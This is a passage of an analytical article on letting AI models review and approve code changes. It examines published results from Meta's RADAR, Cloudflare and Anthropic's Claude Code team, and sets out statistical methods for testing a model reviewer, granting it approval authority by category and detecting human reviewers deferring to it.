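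A second classifier can require another human reviewer even when the risk level doesn't. Changes to some paths always need human review, and any unresolved finding from the bug or security review blocks the merge. The first classifier can exempt a change from human review, but the other layers can only add requirements. The policy doesn't yet tighten automatically when reverts or incidents increase, and the team's engineers want that safeguard before they let more changes merge without human review.

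## Results from companies that use both

Meta, Cloudflare and Anthropic combine rules with a model reviewer and have published figures from everyday use. Meta's figures are the most detailed. Adams and colleagues reported in 2026 that Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and was handling up to 25,000 a day.

Meta built RADAR because code was arriving faster than people could read it. Over one year, significant lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9 percent, and changes per developer per month rose by 51 percent. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the second increase to coding agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

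### The path of an agent change through RADAR

RADAR treats changes differently depending on their source. One of the main sources of agent changes is RACER, a coding agent that works from runbooks. Each runbook is a prewritten prompt for one kind of job, such as removing dead code or moving to a new framework. RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions.

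A runbook qualifies for automatic merging if, over the past 60 days, its changes caused no incidents and engineers rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. It permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that no agent alters the test infrastructure without a person watching.

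A clean record is weak evidence of safety when a runbook has made few changes. Meta requires a minimum number of changes but doesn't publish it. If a runbook lands 10 changes a day for 60 days with no incidents, its true incident rate could still be as high as 0.5 percent, by a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials, here 600). The usual rate at Meta was less than half that, about 0.2 percent in the data behind the earlier risk models. It would take about 1,500 clean changes to show that a runbook is any safer than average.

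A change from an eligible runbook then has to pass three layers:

1. **Fixed rules.** The change must not touch open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code that needs additional reviews.
2. **The Diff Risk Score.** The change must rank among the safest 50 percent if its runbook is on an approved list, and among the safest 20 percent otherwise.
3. **The model reviewer.** The model sorts each edit into safe categories, such as formatting, added tests and refactoring that keeps behaviour the same, or risky ones, such as logic errors, security flaws and substantial structural changes. One risk signal, or a stated confidence below 8 out of 10, blocks the change.

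A change that passes all three merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails any layer goes to a human reviewer. Other sources follow different paths:

| Source of the change | What Meta vets beforehand | Diff Risk Score | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes fixed, mechanical edits | The program, once | Not used | Not used |
| Similar program that uses a language model | Its configuration | Safest 20% | Every change |
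| Runbook on the approved list | 60-day record | Safest 50% | Every change |
| Any other eligible runbook | 60-day record | Safest 20% | Every change |
| Human author | Role, experience, on-call duty | Safest 5% by default | Every change |

A change written by a human can merge as soon as it passes these checks, and a person reviews it afterwards. A stricter second step can waive that review too.

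The query change shows how much can still depend on the model. A runbook for simplifying code could produce it, the fixed rules wouldn't exclude an ordinary database helper, and the risk score might well be low for a six-line edit with a test. If the model misclassified the deleted filter as a refactor, the change would merge unless someone noticed the error during the delay.

### What the safety record measures

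Engineers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. With over half a million changes, differences that large can't be due to chance.

Selection can explain much of these results, because RADAR's changes were chosen for looking safe and would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. In Meta's earlier test of risk models, the half of changes that the best model rated safer had about an eighth of the incident rate of the other half, though people reviewed both halves the same way.

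RADAR's eligibility rules again select for safer changes. Correcting a comment or deleting unused code rarely brings down a service, and a runbook with a recent incident doesn't qualify. These rules might explain the rest of the gap between an eighth and a fiftieth, or the model reviewer might explain some of it. Finding out would require comparing RADAR's changes with equally eligible changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they acknowledge that their figures are not causal estimates.

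The incident ratio is also based on few events. Adams and colleagues publish no counts, but if other changes cause about 2 incidents per 1,000, RADAR's changes, at a fiftieth of that rate, would have caused about 20 in total. According to a footnote, experts examined each incident by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That would be direct evidence that skipping human review did little harm, but the footnote doesn't explain how the experts decided.

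Both rates are also per change reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62 percent of those changes. If the incidents and reverts came only from the changes it merged, the rates per merged change are higher, at about 1/31 of the usual incident rate and just over half the usual revert rate.

The revert figure may be the better guide for most teams. Meta trains the Diff Risk Score on incidents, so the score probably screens out causes of outages better than ordinary mistakes. The two ratios are consistent with this.

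Neither ratio measures what people learn from reading each other's code. Adams and colleagues conclude from a network analysis that losing this learning has been acceptable so far, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but they report no figures from the analysis.

### The looser threshold and the time saved

During the rollout, Meta loosened the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so changes in the safest half could qualify instead of only the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without reducing safety. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31 percent, but they don't give the earlier rate, so the size of any increase is unknown.

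The evidence on safety has a similar gap. The ratios of a third and a fiftieth cover all 535,290 changes, including those from before the threshold moved. If there were 20 incidents, for example, 5 could have come from the first half of the changes and 15 from the second, and the incident rate would have tripled while the overall ratio was still a fiftieth. A team that loosens a threshold should report the results for the newly admitted changes separately.

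Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330 percent longer. Their median would then be 4.3 times RADAR's, which would make the reduction 77 percent.

The median time changes spent waiting for review and being reviewed was only 35 percent lower. If both figures are right, much of the saving probably came from steps other than review, perhaps because simple changes need fewer corrections. The comparison is again between RADAR's simpler changes and other changes, so it doesn't show how much time RADAR would save on the same change.

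### What the model reviewer adds to RADAR

None of these results isolates the model reviewer's effect. Adams and colleagues didn't test RADAR without the model, and they don't report how often the model rejected a change that the rules and the risk score had passed. Mechanical edits skip the model, and they don't break down the totals by source, so some of the 535,290 changes may not have had a second opinion.

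The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what the model is allowed to do:

**Overruling the static checks.** According to one passage, the model lets RADAR approve changes that static checks might flag as risky, such as large but trivial refactors. According to another, a change must pass every layer, so the model can only block changes. Both can be true if the first passage refers to checks that RADAR doesn't use. RADAR's fixed rules for agent changes have no size limit, so a large rename can reach the model without the model overruling anything. But the model might still reject the rename, because "substantial structural changes" and high review effort are both risk signals.

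**Approving changes in behaviour.** The descriptions of the model and the pipeline seem to differ on whether the model can approve functional changes. In the first, every edit must fit a safe category, and the listed categories mostly cover edits that don't change behaviour. In the second, the model can also pass a functional change that it judges correct and low in risk. The list of categories may be incomplete, but a team copying the design would have to decide whether to let the model approve functional changes, which demands much more of it.

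One organisation within Meta, which the paper calls OrgA, set such a loose threshold for agent changes that it effectively relies on the model instead of the risk score. Elsewhere, however, the paper lists OrgA's thresholds as the ordinary 50 and 20 percent. The passages may describe different periods, but nothing in the paper confirms or rules this out.

The last conflict matters most because it affects how much depends on the model's approval. If every layer must pass, a mistaken approval by the model can do harm only when the risk score has also rated the change as safe, so the model's approval matters far more where the score is bypassed. OrgA's results would therefore be the best available evidence on the model itself, but Adams and colleagues pool them with everyone else's.

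### A randomised trial on Meta's riskiest changes

Meta has better evidence on the riskiest changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5 percent by Diff Risk Score. Meta chose at random which changes got extra attention, so selection can't explain the results.

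In the treatment group, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code. If the author tried to merge while the risk was unresolved, the system showed a warning. The author could resolve the risk by getting approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a way to undo the change safely, such as a switch that turns the new code off. The author could also give a reason and merge anyway, but few did.

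The treatment led to more comments and more revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. If the 9.56 percent figure is a relative increase, a share of 20 percent would become about 22 percent.

An author might lower a change's score just by improving the title or test plan, without making the change safer. The trial may also have been too small to measure incidents directly. In Meta's earlier test, about 0.9 percent of the riskiest 5 percent of changes caused an incident. At that rate, 15,000 changes would cause about 130 incidents, and the trial could reliably detect only a fall of 40 percent or more.

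In a second trial, on more than 5,000 high-risk changes, Paraspatki and colleagues replaced Meta's existing reviewer recommender, which the company had tuned to find people who would respond quickly. The new one favoured people who had recently done substantial work on the same code. The reviewers it recommended wrote 9.94 percent more comments and gave 7.77 percent more approvals, with no significant increase in reviewing time. A team that uses risk scores to decide which changes people review should therefore also consider who reviews them.

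### Cloudflare's first month

Cloudflare uses rules to decide how many models review a merge request, and the models' findings determine whether it can merge. A critical finding blocks the merge. An isolated warning doesn't, but if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, the system withdraws any earlier approval. An engineer can force an approval regardless of the findings by commenting "break glass".

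Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. At an average of $1.19 each, the reviews cost about $156,000, or $3.25 per merge request.

| Review level | Reviews | Average cost | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 24,529 | $0.20 | $4,900 |
| Lite | 27,558 | $0.67 | $18,500 |
| Full | 78,611 | $1.68 | $132,100 |

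If every review had cost as much as a full one, the total would have been about $220,000. The rules saved at most about $64,000, and probably less, because small changes are cheaper to review even with all the agents.

Part of the saving comes from using cheaper models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 normally coordinate the reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex look for bugs and security flaws, and Kimi K2.5 handles text such as documentation. In a trivial review, Sonnet coordinates instead, and a single general reviewer reads the code.

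When the rules underrate a change's risk, this design also gives the change a lighter model review. The query change could get a trivial review, without the security specialist that is most likely to notice a leak between customers. The general reviewer may still catch the leak, but Cloudflare publishes no detection rates by review level.

The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. By Cloudflare's counts, the code quality reviewer rated 6,460 of its 74,898 findings critical, or 8.6 percent, compared with 484 of 11,985, or 4 percent, for the security reviewer. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, which is inconsistent with these counts.

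Cloudflare is proudest of its low override rate. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or on 0.6 percent of merge requests. But most merge requests probably never needed an override, because the system is biased towards approval. The share of blocked merge requests that engineers forced through would be more useful. Cloudflare doesn't report how many merge requests the system blocked, but if it blocked one in ten, that share would be about 6 percent.

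Engineers also have an easier way to reject a finding. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved in the next review. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinating model evaluates the developer's reasons and may reply with a counterargument. The 288 overrides therefore leave out most disagreements, and some of the overrides may have been made for urgent repairs rather than because a finding was wrong.

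The published figures show that the system is fast and affordable and that engineers tolerate it, but they include no revert or incident rates, so they don't show whether it prevents failures. Cloudflare doesn't regard the system as a replacement for human review. It reports that the models struggle with bugs that depend on timing and with understanding why a system was designed the way it was. The models can also flag a changed interface but can't confirm that every program that relies on it has been updated.

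### Fewer reverts on the Claude Code team

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported that merged pull requests on its Claude Code team more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40 percent.

A smaller share can still mean more reverts. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5 percent of them, or 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3 percent, it would have reverted 60.

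The share can also fall without any improvement in review. Suppose the September pull requests were 1,000 like those in June, with the same 50 reverts, and 1,000 simple documentation fixes, with 10 reverts. The overall share would again be 3 percent. The mix of work may well have shifted, because agents were doing more of it. In July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that an agent working from the company's Slack channels was landing 65 percent of the product engineering pull requests. Its uses include fixing bugs as people report them.

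InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had already been using the model reviewer for several months by the spring, so its introduction can't by itself explain the fall. The reviewer may have improved over the summer. According to Wu, the team adds pull requests that caused incidents to a test set and switches to a new model once it does better on the whole set. But newer models also write the code, so fewer defects may have reached the reviewer.

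Anthropic itself describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process", in a statement quoted by ITPro. Besides the security review and risk-based approvals covered earlier, @IT lists these layers:

- Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent with no memory of the work reads the diff.
- Automated tests, type checks and builds can block the merge.
- A merge queue tests each change again together with the latest code, which catches changes that work alone but fail in combination.
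- New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, behind a switch, and then to the public in stages.

Some of these layers may have been in place before June, and others may have been added during the summer. The team has invested heavily in undoing mistakes quickly, which is good for users but makes reverts harder to interpret. When a new feature malfunctions, the team can use the switches to turn it off without reverting the pull request, so the share reverted may miss the defect.

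People also still review some of the riskiest code. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says she wants domain experts to read security-sensitive changes and anything that affects trust boundaries. These are the points where a program handles data or commands it shouldn't automatically trust. Wu told Willison that code owners check every critical change to the core of the product, while the model increasingly reviews the outer layers on its own. The revert figure covers both kinds of code, so it can't show how the model does without a human reviewer.

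The Claude Code team tracks incidents as well as reverts, reasoning that a rise in either would mean it had only moved human work from review to repair. The figures Anthropic gave with the launch of Claude Ship don't include an incident rate. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* shows why one would be useful. At Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write more than 80 percent of new code. Incidents grew roughly in proportion, so engineers had more of them to handle even though each change was about as safe as before.

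## Testing the second opinion before it can approve changes

Other teams can't tell from these results how well a model reviewer would do on their code, so they have to run their own tests. Yang and colleagues found that CRBugBench scores fell by up to a quarter on private code, and they recommend that teams build a test from the history of their own repositories.

### Collect changes with known outcomes

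The team starts with its reverts, incidents and bug fixes, and traces each one to the change that caused it. A revert identifies the change it undoes, and an incident report often leads to the change responsible. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), for example, traced a company's fault reports to the merge requests that caused the faults. An ordinary bug fix doesn't identify its cause, so researchers, including Kamei and colleagues, usually trace it to the change that last modified the repaired lines. This procedure is called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller.

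SZZ often identifies the wrong change as the source of a bug, such as one that only reformatted a faulty line. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) ran six versions of it on 79 Java bug fixes whose developers had named the change that introduced the bug. Depending on the version, 24 to 54 percent of the changes SZZ identified were correct, and it found 42 to 66 percent of the changes that had introduced the bugs.

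SZZ fails completely on defects like the query change, which deleted a filter. The repair only adds a line, so SZZ has no old line to look up. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools in nine configurations on artificial project histories. In 14 cases where the fix only added code, no configuration returned any change. A test set built this way would leave out many deleted safeguards and missing permission checks, which are among the defects a team most wants a second opinion on.

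A coding agent traces bugs better. When Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code the repository and the fix, it reached a precision of 77 percent and a recall of 78 percent, at about 17 cents per bug. They examined the 22 bugs on which it disagreed with the developers' labels at least once. The agent was wrong on 6, the label was wrong on 7, and the other 9 were ambiguous, for instance because one change introduced a hidden fault and a later change triggered it. Correcting or removing those labels raised the agent's F1 from 0.77 to 0.94. That figure may be too high, because the researchers rechecked only the labels the agent had disagreed with.

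Security defects add a step, because someone first has to identify which past commits were security fixes. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic methods for finding these commits in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two of the methods had only 16 commits in common, and each listed more than 100 that the other didn't.

Wrong labels can make a good reviewer look worse than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 changes labelled defective are harmless. A reviewer that flags 70 of the 80 real defects and 2 of the harmless changes has a true recall of 88 percent, but its measured recall is 72 percent. An engineer should therefore check the labels by hand, or at least a sample of them. For CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues kept the 1,168 best-supported links between a fix and an earlier pull request, but a model that checked those links accepted only 736.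 After further screening, the researchers read 40 of the bugs in the final dataset and judged 37 valid.

Many defects never get a label, because they lie dormant or because someone fixes them while doing other work. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) cites research by Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, who found that these labels aren't missing at random. In that research, defect predictors trained on noisy labels typically reached only about 60 percent of the recall of those trained on clean ones.

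Reverts and incidents also cover only the defects that were merged. If people read every change that the rules flag and fix the defects before merging, those defects never appear in the record, and the rules look less effective than they are. The team should therefore add defects that people caught in review, but most review comments don't describe defects. Yang and colleagues' filter kept 865 of 8,639 sampled comment threads as bugs. Bugs that reviewers caught are also easier for models to find than bugs that reviewers missed, so the two groups need separate scores.

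Planted defects can test for failures that have never happened, such as a data leak between customers. The team knows exactly what is wrong and has a clean version of the same change for comparison. But the person planting the defects decides how hard the test is. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided bugs that crash the program because reviewers would find them too easily, but another team might not be so careful. Planted defects are best used to check separately whether the reviewer can catch particular disasters, and they shouldn't count towards its overall miss rate.

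The set also needs changes without serious defects, to measure false alarms. The team can pick these at random from changes merged several months ago, so that most serious defects have had time to surface. It can then read any change the model flags before counting the flag as a false alarm. Older samples contain fewer changes written by agents, so the team has to balance age against resemblance to current work. Each test copy of the repository should include history only up to the moment of review, as in CRBugBench, or the model could find the later fix.

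### Measure what the model adds to the rules

The team then runs both checks on every change in the set, at the thresholds it plans to use. Because the model has a flip rate, it should run the model as it will in production, whether that means one review or a vote. Suppose the set contains 200 defects:

| | Model caught it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules caught it | 70 | 50 |
| Rules missed it | 30 | 50 |

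The rules alone catch 120 defects, or 60 percent, and the two checks together catch 150, or 75 percent. The model adds the 30 defects that only it caught, a gain of 15 percentage points. With a sample of this size, the true gain could plausibly be from 11 to 21 points. The two checks' misses overlap somewhat, with an error correlation φ of about 0.2. Both checks missed 50 defects, while independent checks with the same miss rates would both have missed 40.

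If the team let the model clear any change, it would release the 50 defects that only the rules caught.

The gain also has to justify the extra reading. Suppose the model flags 7 percent of sound changes that the rules passed. The test set contains far more defects than normal work does, so the team has to apply these rates to its real mix of changes:

| Share of changes that are defective | Extra defects caught per 10,000 changes | Extra false alarms | Extra reviews per extra defect | Reading time per extra defect, at 20 minutes a review |
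|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 693 | 47 | 16 hours |
| 5% | 75 | 665 | 10 | 3 hours |

Sixteen hours of reading is well spent if it prevents a leak of customer data but excessive if it only prevents a misplaced button, so a team with enough data should fill in the tables separately for sensitive and ordinary code.

The same set can't show whether the model beats human reviewers unless it reflects how often reviewers catch defects. CRBugBench can't, for example, because Yang and colleagues fixed the share of defects that human reviewers caught at half.

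### Work out how much data the test needs

A reviewer that catches every defect in a small test may still miss many others. If it misses a share m of all defects, its chance of catching all n defects in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 3 percent and 100 defects, that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A team that sees no misses in 100 defects can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 3 percent.

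| Defects in the test | Highest plausible miss rate if the reviewer misses none | Plausible range if it misses 20% | Changes needed if 1% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10–37% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13–29% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 16–25% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18–23% | 100,000 |

Cloudflare handles 10,000 changes in just over a week, but a team that makes 200 changes a week needs about a year to reach that number. If only incidents count as defects, and they are as rare as at Meta, a team needs about 50,000 changes to collect 100 of them. Most teams therefore have to rely on old defects. A small team may never have enough to establish a low miss rate, but it can still use the model to raise risk levels.

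The calculation assumes that the defects are independent. If 40 of the 100 came from one faulty migration script, they count for little more than a single defect. The team should also split the set before adjusting the prompt, and save the more recent part for the final test. Otherwise the prompt may suit those particular defects and do worse on new ones.

### Run the reviewer in observe-only mode

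The next step is to run the reviewer on live changes in observe-only mode, because tests on old changes can't show how it handles the current codebase and the agents now working on it. Anthropic recommends this to most Claude Approvals customers before they require the tool's approval, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic also advises them to start with a single repository and set monthly spending limits, according to The Tech Portal. Teams using GitHub's Copilot reviewer can log its approval assessment in each review while leaving actual approvals switched off.

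For each change, the log should hold the rule level, the model's findings and proposed decision, and the versions of the model and prompt. The team then adds what the human reviewer decided, what the author had to correct, and any later revert or incident. The most useful entries are changes the model would have approved but the reviewer sent back for a real defect. These appear within days, whereas a revert can take months.

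Reviewers shouldn't see the model's verdict before they reach their own, because seeing it will make them more likely to agree with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it. Some products show reviewers the verdict by default. CodeAnt, which sells automated approval, offers a trial mode that posts the tool's decision, reasons, risk level and confidence. A team that wants an independent comparison has to send this information to a log that reviewers don't read.

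GitLab plans to log human corrections to risk levels, which would provide labels with little extra effort, but reviewers will probably correct ratings that are too high more often than ratings that are too low. A reviewer who sees a trivial change rated high has a reason to object, while one who sees a dangerous change rated low may never look closely enough to notice. The absence of a correction is therefore weak evidence that the level was right. GitLab's design also leaves open how administrators will see where the model goes wrong, and what reviewers should do with a high rating while ratings don't affect how changes are handled.

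A short trial can't replace the historical test. At 500 changes a week, with 1 percent defective, four weeks produce about 20 defects, which is too few to measure a miss rate. The trial is still long enough to expose crashes, unexpected costs and misread policies.

### Grant authority one category at a time

Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far supports review without people only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. cubic, another company that sells automated approval, says suitable changes include documentation, test-only changes and small configuration edits.

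Documentation changes are the best place to start, as long as the category excludes files that agents read as instructions. Test-only and configuration changes need tighter limits, because a test-only change can delete the test that would have caught the next bug, and a one-line configuration edit can take down a service. For test-only changes, the team might allow only those that add tests.

The team should set the entry condition for each category before it sees the results. It might require 1,000 changes that the model would have approved, with no revert or serious correction among them, which puts the defect rate below about 0.3 percent if people would have noticed the defects. The team also has to decide what happens when the model can't properly review a change. CodeAnt's rules are a sensible example. Its tool withholds approval if the model fails, if new commits have arrived since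 the review, or if a change has more than 300 files. A person must also review any change to the approval rules, so that no pull request can loosen the rules that apply to it.

**Random audits.** Once the model can approve changes, people should still read a random sample of them. If the model approves 1,000 changes a week and people read 5 percent, they will have read 600 after 12 weeks. Finding no defects would put the defect rate below 0.5 percent if the readers notice every defect, or below 1 percent if they notice half. The sample has to be random, because readers who choose for themselves will pick changes that look suspicious.

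Ideally, the team draws the sample before the changes merge and sends it through ordinary human review, without telling reviewers that the model approved the changes. The team can then also compare equally eligible changes that people did and didn't review, which RADAR's results don't allow. This takes time, because the team needs about 2,300 changes in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the revert rate from 1 to 2 percent.

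The team should repeat the historical test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the mix of agents that write the code. A model that catches more bugs overall can still miss some that the older model caught. Yang and colleagues found upgrades like this, with a regression rate of 8.9 percent. If a new version catches 106 of the 200 test defects instead of 100, it may have gained 20 and lost 14, and someone should read those 14 before the team switches.

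Prompts don't carry over reliably from one model to another either. Asking for more comprehensive findings raised the share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol caught by about 5 percentage points but made little difference for Claude Opus 5. Switching models can also raise costs sharply. In Claude Code, Opus 5 started an average of nine helper agents per review, while Opus 4.8 almost never started any.

If an audit or a retest turns up a serious miss, the category should go back to observe-only mode until the team understands the cause.

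### Watch how people respond to the model

Tests of the model alone can't show how people will behave once they see its verdict. Three signs suggest human review is weakening, though each can also have a harmless explanation.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| People approve a growing share of agent changes | The agents have improved | Compare with reverts and audit results |
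| Authors ignore the model's comments | The comments are wrong or trivial | Have an engineer read a sample of ignored comments |
| Reviewers almost never disagree with the model's risk level | The level is usually right | Hide the level on a random tenth of changes |

The best evidence on the first sign comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests in public projects during 2025. With reviews ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth to 42.4 percent in the latest, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Comparing the early and late halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't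 simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But they didn't measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. By contrast, in the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers gave code labelled as AI-written the same scrutiny as other code and spent more time on it. The two results are compatible, since ten-minute tasks can't show the effect of months of routine approvals. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside later defects. These rates should count only human reviews, because recorded review activity on agent changes often doesn't mean that a person evaluated the code, as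 *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* points out.

If a new reviewer starts out poorly, developers may keep ignoring its comments even after it improves. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said early versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. This is another reason to hide a new reviewer's comments until its false alarm rate is tolerable.

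Deference is harder to see, because a reviewer who agrees with the model looks the same whether or not they have read the code. Tufano and colleagues tested its effects with 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from nothing, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. Developers kept 89 percent of the issues that GPT-4 raised, and when given either kind of review, they mostly commented on the places it pointed to. GPT-4's review helped them find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. Neither kind of review saved time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

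GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would point to more of the right places. Deferring to the better model would do less harm on average, but it would not help catch the defects that model misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment on a different task, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Correcting a wrong "low risk" rating takes a lot of effort, because the reviewer has to read the whole change. In the *Level Up!* survey, 46 percent of developers worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Of the most severe problems, this was the only one for which developers offered no helpful strategy.

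A team can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by hiding its risk rating on a random tenth of the changes they review. If reviewers find real defects in 4 percent of low-rated changes when the rating is hidden but in only 2 percent when it is shown, seeing the rating is causing them to miss half of the defective changes they would otherwise catch. In that case, the team should show the rating only after the reviewer has decided.
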